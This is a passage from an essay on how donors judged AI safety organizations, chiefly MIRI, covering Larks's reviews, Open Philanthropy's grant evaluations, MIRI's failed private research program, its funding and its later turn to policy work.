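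Ó hÉigeartaigh also described policy work that he recognized was outside the review's scope. The House of Lords had asked CSER for briefs on subjects including AI safety and existential risk. CSER had also mentored a student, Natalie Jones, who co-wrote a paper on how British policymaking could represent future generations. It then helped her and other students set up a parliamentary group on the subject, as the paper had recommended. Outsiders can check that the group exists and that CSER provides its secretariat, but they would find it much harder to judge whether the group makes a catastrophe less likely. That difficulty was part of Larks's reason for leaving such work out.

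In 2019 Larks still thought CSER's research was not focused enough to justify a donation for work on AI. A year later he wrote, in cipher, that he had been quite harsh on CSER in the past, and that its productivity and focus seemed to have improved significantly. He said he would probably donate to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research groups, and that this would indirectly support CSER.

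## Where the two sides part, and what the record shows

### What expert readers learned from MIRI's papers

Larks's method assumes that a reader can form a useful opinion of the value of an organization's papers. He read MIRI's papers alone and could not always follow the mathematics. In 2016 Open Philanthropy evaluated MIRI's research with far more help. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and divided them among four technical advisers and eight outside academics. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. He, his colleagues and the advisers then met for a full day to compare impressions.

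They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risk from AI compared with other research they might fund. They compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The reviewer of one paper, however, thought few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead.

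Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI anything had little to do with the papers. MIRI had written about the danger from AI when very few others did, it might draw more researchers into the field, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its verdict because it could find few people clearly qualified to judge. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems the longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. And MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work. If MIRI was right, their reaction was weak evidence about its progress.

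Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was close to what it had decided against giving in 2016. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it explained that the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety. It had also made more grants in the field by then and worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it skeptical, but it now had better grounds to think that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

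That is a reason to fund a long shot, and a funder who reasons this way can accept many unimpressed readers if one well-qualified reader is impressed. A donor looking for good average value, as Larks was, would have weighed the same reviews differently.

In 2017, Dewey gave MIRI's work on the design of reliable agents about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build safe AI, assuming the work matured and little other safety research was done. He lowered this to about 10% because other approaches looked more promising, especially training AI systems to reason from human examples. His main doubt was whether real AI systems would resemble MIRI's theories, which nobody can settle by checking a proof. The advisers had agreed in 2016 that the work was especially unlikely to help if powerful AI came from deep learning within twenty years. Deep learning has produced the most capable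 systems of the decade since, so the skeptical readers' view has held up well on this point.

Reading the research did reveal something, but Open Philanthropy needed a dozen reviewers and a lot of staff time to reach a tentative view of five results from one organization. Larks covered many organizations every December, so his opinion of any one mathematical paper deserves less confidence than Open Philanthropy's. Even Open Philanthropy more than doubled its annual support after hearing from one more expert.

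### How the private program turned out

In 2017, MIRI began the research that it later kept private. At the end of 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They had been looking for a new foundation for building AI systems with goals that people had chosen, without depending on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train neural networks. Soares did not know whether the researchers had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong, but he thought they had been moving too slowly given how soon he expected advanced AI. Some staff left, and others stayed to try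 to rescue the project.

The announcement described the aim of the research but not its results. Of the other work MIRI published in 2020, it was proudest of two theoretical frameworks. Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, and infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering. But MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. A donor who relied only on the public work would have formed a reasonable view of those frameworks but learned almost nothing about MIRI's largest program.

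The admission weakens Larks's suspicions about secret research. It is evidence against deliberate deception, because a group lying about its progress would have had little reason to announce a failure. It is also some evidence against lasting self-deception, because MIRI's leaders gave up on the project after about three years. The supporter who argued with Larks in 2019 had feared learning after five years that MIRI had long been losing hope, but he had to wait only one. He had also rightly taken MIRI's admission of slow progress in 2019 more seriously than Larks did.

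It is harder to say whether secrecy contributed to the failure. Thomas Kwa, who worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, described a later project in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (2023). He belonged to a small team that Soares advised for about four hours a day in one week out of six. The team could freely share its own ideas but needed Soares's permission to share his. Because the team was meant to absorb his way of thinking, its members often could not tell which ideas were whose. They would have needed a long conversation about where each idea came from before sharing it, which discouraged them from sharing anything.

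Soares also withheld most of his detailed thinking from the team itself, because he thought it was too close to insights that could make AI more powerful. So Kwa's team got only part of the freedom to explore ideas together that Soares had, in 2018, expected privacy to bring.

The team also missed useful criticism. When it finally discussed its work with Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at MIRI, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. Kwa thought MIRI had been too cautious. He suggested that the team could have worked in public until it began to get impressive results and then gone private, since it was unlikely to make a breakthrough all at once. His suggestion depends on researchers noticing in time that a result is dangerous, which Soares had thought very hard to do.

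But Kwa attributed the poor results more to the team's inexperience, the difficulty of communicating with Soares and a lack of concrete problems to work on than to secrecy. A teammate who joined in May 2023 objected to the general impression Kwa's account gave. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, another researcher still believed that some research should be highly secret, but had come away from MIRI with a "somewhat burned-out feeling" about doing such research.

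Most attempts at fundamental research on a very hard problem fail, so one failure is weak evidence about whether secrecy does harm. Suppose that 10% of such programs succeed when researchers work openly, and that secrecy either makes no difference or halves the figure to 5%. The chance of failure is then 90% if secrecy is harmless and 95% if it is harmful. After seeing one secret program fail, a donor who had thought the two possibilities equally likely would move from 50% to about 51% confidence that secrecy does harm. To learn much from failure rates, she would need to compare many secret programs with many similar open ones.

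In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that nobody, MIRI included, had made much technical progress relative to what was needed. If he was right, the researchers who published did not succeed either, which makes the comparison even harder. MIRI is not a neutral judge of rival work, but open research had not produced an agreed solution that a donor could cite against his view.

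### Who paid for research that outsiders could not read

MIRI's spending rose quickly after it adopted the policy, from $3.75 million in 2018 to just over $7.4 million in 2020, though some of the increase came from moving staff during the pandemic. Its small donors could not have paid for this. The fundraiser it held just after announcing the policy brought in a little under $1 million, about a fifth short of the $1.2 million that MIRI (2018) set as its second target.

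Open Philanthropy supplied much of the rest. In February 2019, three months after the announcement, it recommended a two-year grant that eventually came to $2,652,500. In April 2020 it followed with $7,703,750 over two years, then the largest grant in MIRI's history. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the second half of the 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its expected budget. Other institutions gave smaller sums that year, including $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (half of what MIRI had been counting on) and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund.

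Larks had hoped that large donors might read secret research and vouch for it to everyone else. Open Philanthropy was the obvious candidate, but its published reasons do not show that it did this. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, it wrote that its view of the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI had changed little, and did not mention reading any private results. It gave the same explanation in 2020 for a grant almost three times as large. Its staff may have learned more in conversation, but if so they did not pass it on to other donors.

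A committee set the size of both grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, staff and trusted outside advisers read and discussed material that the organizations had submitted, and then each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget. The grants were the averages of their proposals. Open Philanthropy adopted this system partly because it found it hard to understand its grantees well enough to hold them accountable. It added that individual donors sometimes seemed to think its investigations had been deeper than they were. A small donor who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy did was relying on a check that Open Philanthropy thought inadequate.

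Private evaluation had worked better in 2016, when logical induction was still confidential. MIRI presented the unwritten result to Dewey and Christiano, who reviewed it for Open Philanthropy. This is close to what Larks had in mind. Even with this access, Open Philanthropy remained substantially uncertain about the result until it could study a written version, and it made the larger grant only after MIRI had published the paper and the machine-learning researcher had praised the work.

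MIRI's fundraising is a poor measure of how secrecy affected donations, because cryptocurrency prices affected them too. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, several people who had grown rich from cryptocurrency gave to MIRI in 2017, when prices were very high. A drop in donations in 2018 would therefore not show that donors disliked the new policy. The windfall also encouraged MIRI to spend more. MIRI explained in its 2018 appeal that the unexpected money let it recruit more widely, and that its spending that year reached the level it had originally forecast for 2019.

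In May 2021, five months after Soares announced that the private research had largely failed, MIRI received the largest gift in its history. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reported $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and almost $4.4 million from Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network. MIRI did not give either donor's reasons. Both had supported it in 2017, before the policy existed, and both held assets that had risen sharply in value. They were probably like the donor in the earlier example who starts out 90% confident in a group and loses little of that confidence after a year without published research.

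The terms of the investor's gift let MIRI spend up to $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024 and the remainder in 2025. So for several years MIRI had much less need to satisfy donors who wanted to see results. Larks's refusal may have been a sound decision about his own money, but it could not put much pressure on an organization with backers like these.

### Small donors after the reviews

Larks announced in August 2022 that he would not write another review because the work took a lot of time, he was busy, and he now had many conflicts of interest. He had written the reviews partly to stay involved in the community, and his involvement no longer seemed in doubt. He also gave a reason that would apply to any small donor. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund had more money to give than the field had received when he started. If they already supported a large organization,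 they would give it less when a small donor gave more. If they had rejected one, a small donor who disagreed was probably wrong. There might still be small organizations they had never heard of, but Larks doubted he could help anyone find those.

He was placing a lot of trust in funders he had once criticized for relying on a few insiders, and more money does not fix that problem. One reader replied that the reviews could now do good by changing the large funders' minds. The money was also less secure than it looked, because FTX collapsed that November, along with its Future Fund.

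Larks later called the reviews a huge amount of somewhat painful work and said it was never clear how many people they helped. Some donors told him they had benefited, occasionally years afterward, but they generally didn't say how much. A reader from Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, offered to consider paying him retroactively for the old reviews or commissioning new ones. Larks had once planned to reward safety researchers in the same way.

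In 2023 a researcher named Gavin and his collaborators published the closest successor to Larks's comparison, a long index of active work on technical AI safety. For many of the projects they listed recent outputs, the approximate number of full-time workers and the money available, which a donor would need to repeat the comparison. They did not make the comparison themselves. They said that directing donations was not their main aim, and suggested that readers who wanted to give should use specialist funds. They also left out governance and secret research, so a donor would have found little about MIRI's private work or its newer policy work.

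By then MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of research, a change it decided on in 2023. Its aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward AI that is smarter than humans. Bourgon explained that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. He still thought the new plan was very unlikely to succeed, but better than the alternatives he knew of. One colleague disagreed and wanted to keep a substantial focus on technical research, where MIRI might have more to contribute in the longer term.

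This reverses the difficulty donors had in 2018, when they could not read MIRI's private research. Anybody can read an article that argues for a halt to AI development, but donors cannot easily learn whether it changes anything. Bourgon reported that an article by Yudkowsky had been the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and that he had taken part in a forum at the US Senate himself. These are signs of attention, but they do not show how much MIRI changed anyone's opinion. Larks had left outreach out for that reason, so his method has little to offer a donor considering MIRI today.

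Some donors still want to know what their money funds. During MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI 2025), a reader asked for a list of projects with their costs. For projects too dangerous to describe, the reader suggested giving the hours of work, the general type of project and whether it was still active. An organization could share these details without revealing a dangerous idea, and they would help a donor notice a program that had taken years of work without producing results.

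Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, replied that secrecy was not why MIRI didn't publish complete lists. It published some outputs and budget figures, but it wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying them exhaustively. MIRI therefore saw itself as seeking money from only one of "the two kinds of donors", and Larks was plainly the other kind. This candid answer leaves a donor to decide how far she trusts MIRI's judgment, as the supporter did in 2019.

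Even for organizations that do publish, papers become weaker evidence if researchers can use AI to write them without understanding the results. A difficult proof that takes months of skilled work shows that an organization employs capable people, even if the donor cannot follow the argument. She could not infer this as safely from a proof that an AI system might have written. The result might be just as true and useful, but a group that got it by running a widely available system would have added less than it seemed, because somebody else could have done the same. Larks considered this when he asked how replaceable a paper was.

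When papers are easy to produce, a donor who reads for relevance, as Dewey did, would lose less than one who counts papers or takes difficulty as a sign of quality, since a paper that solves the wrong problem is no more useful for being easy to write. AI safety organizations could help the second donor by recording their researchers explaining each paper, which would give her some evidence of what they understood even if she did not know them personally.
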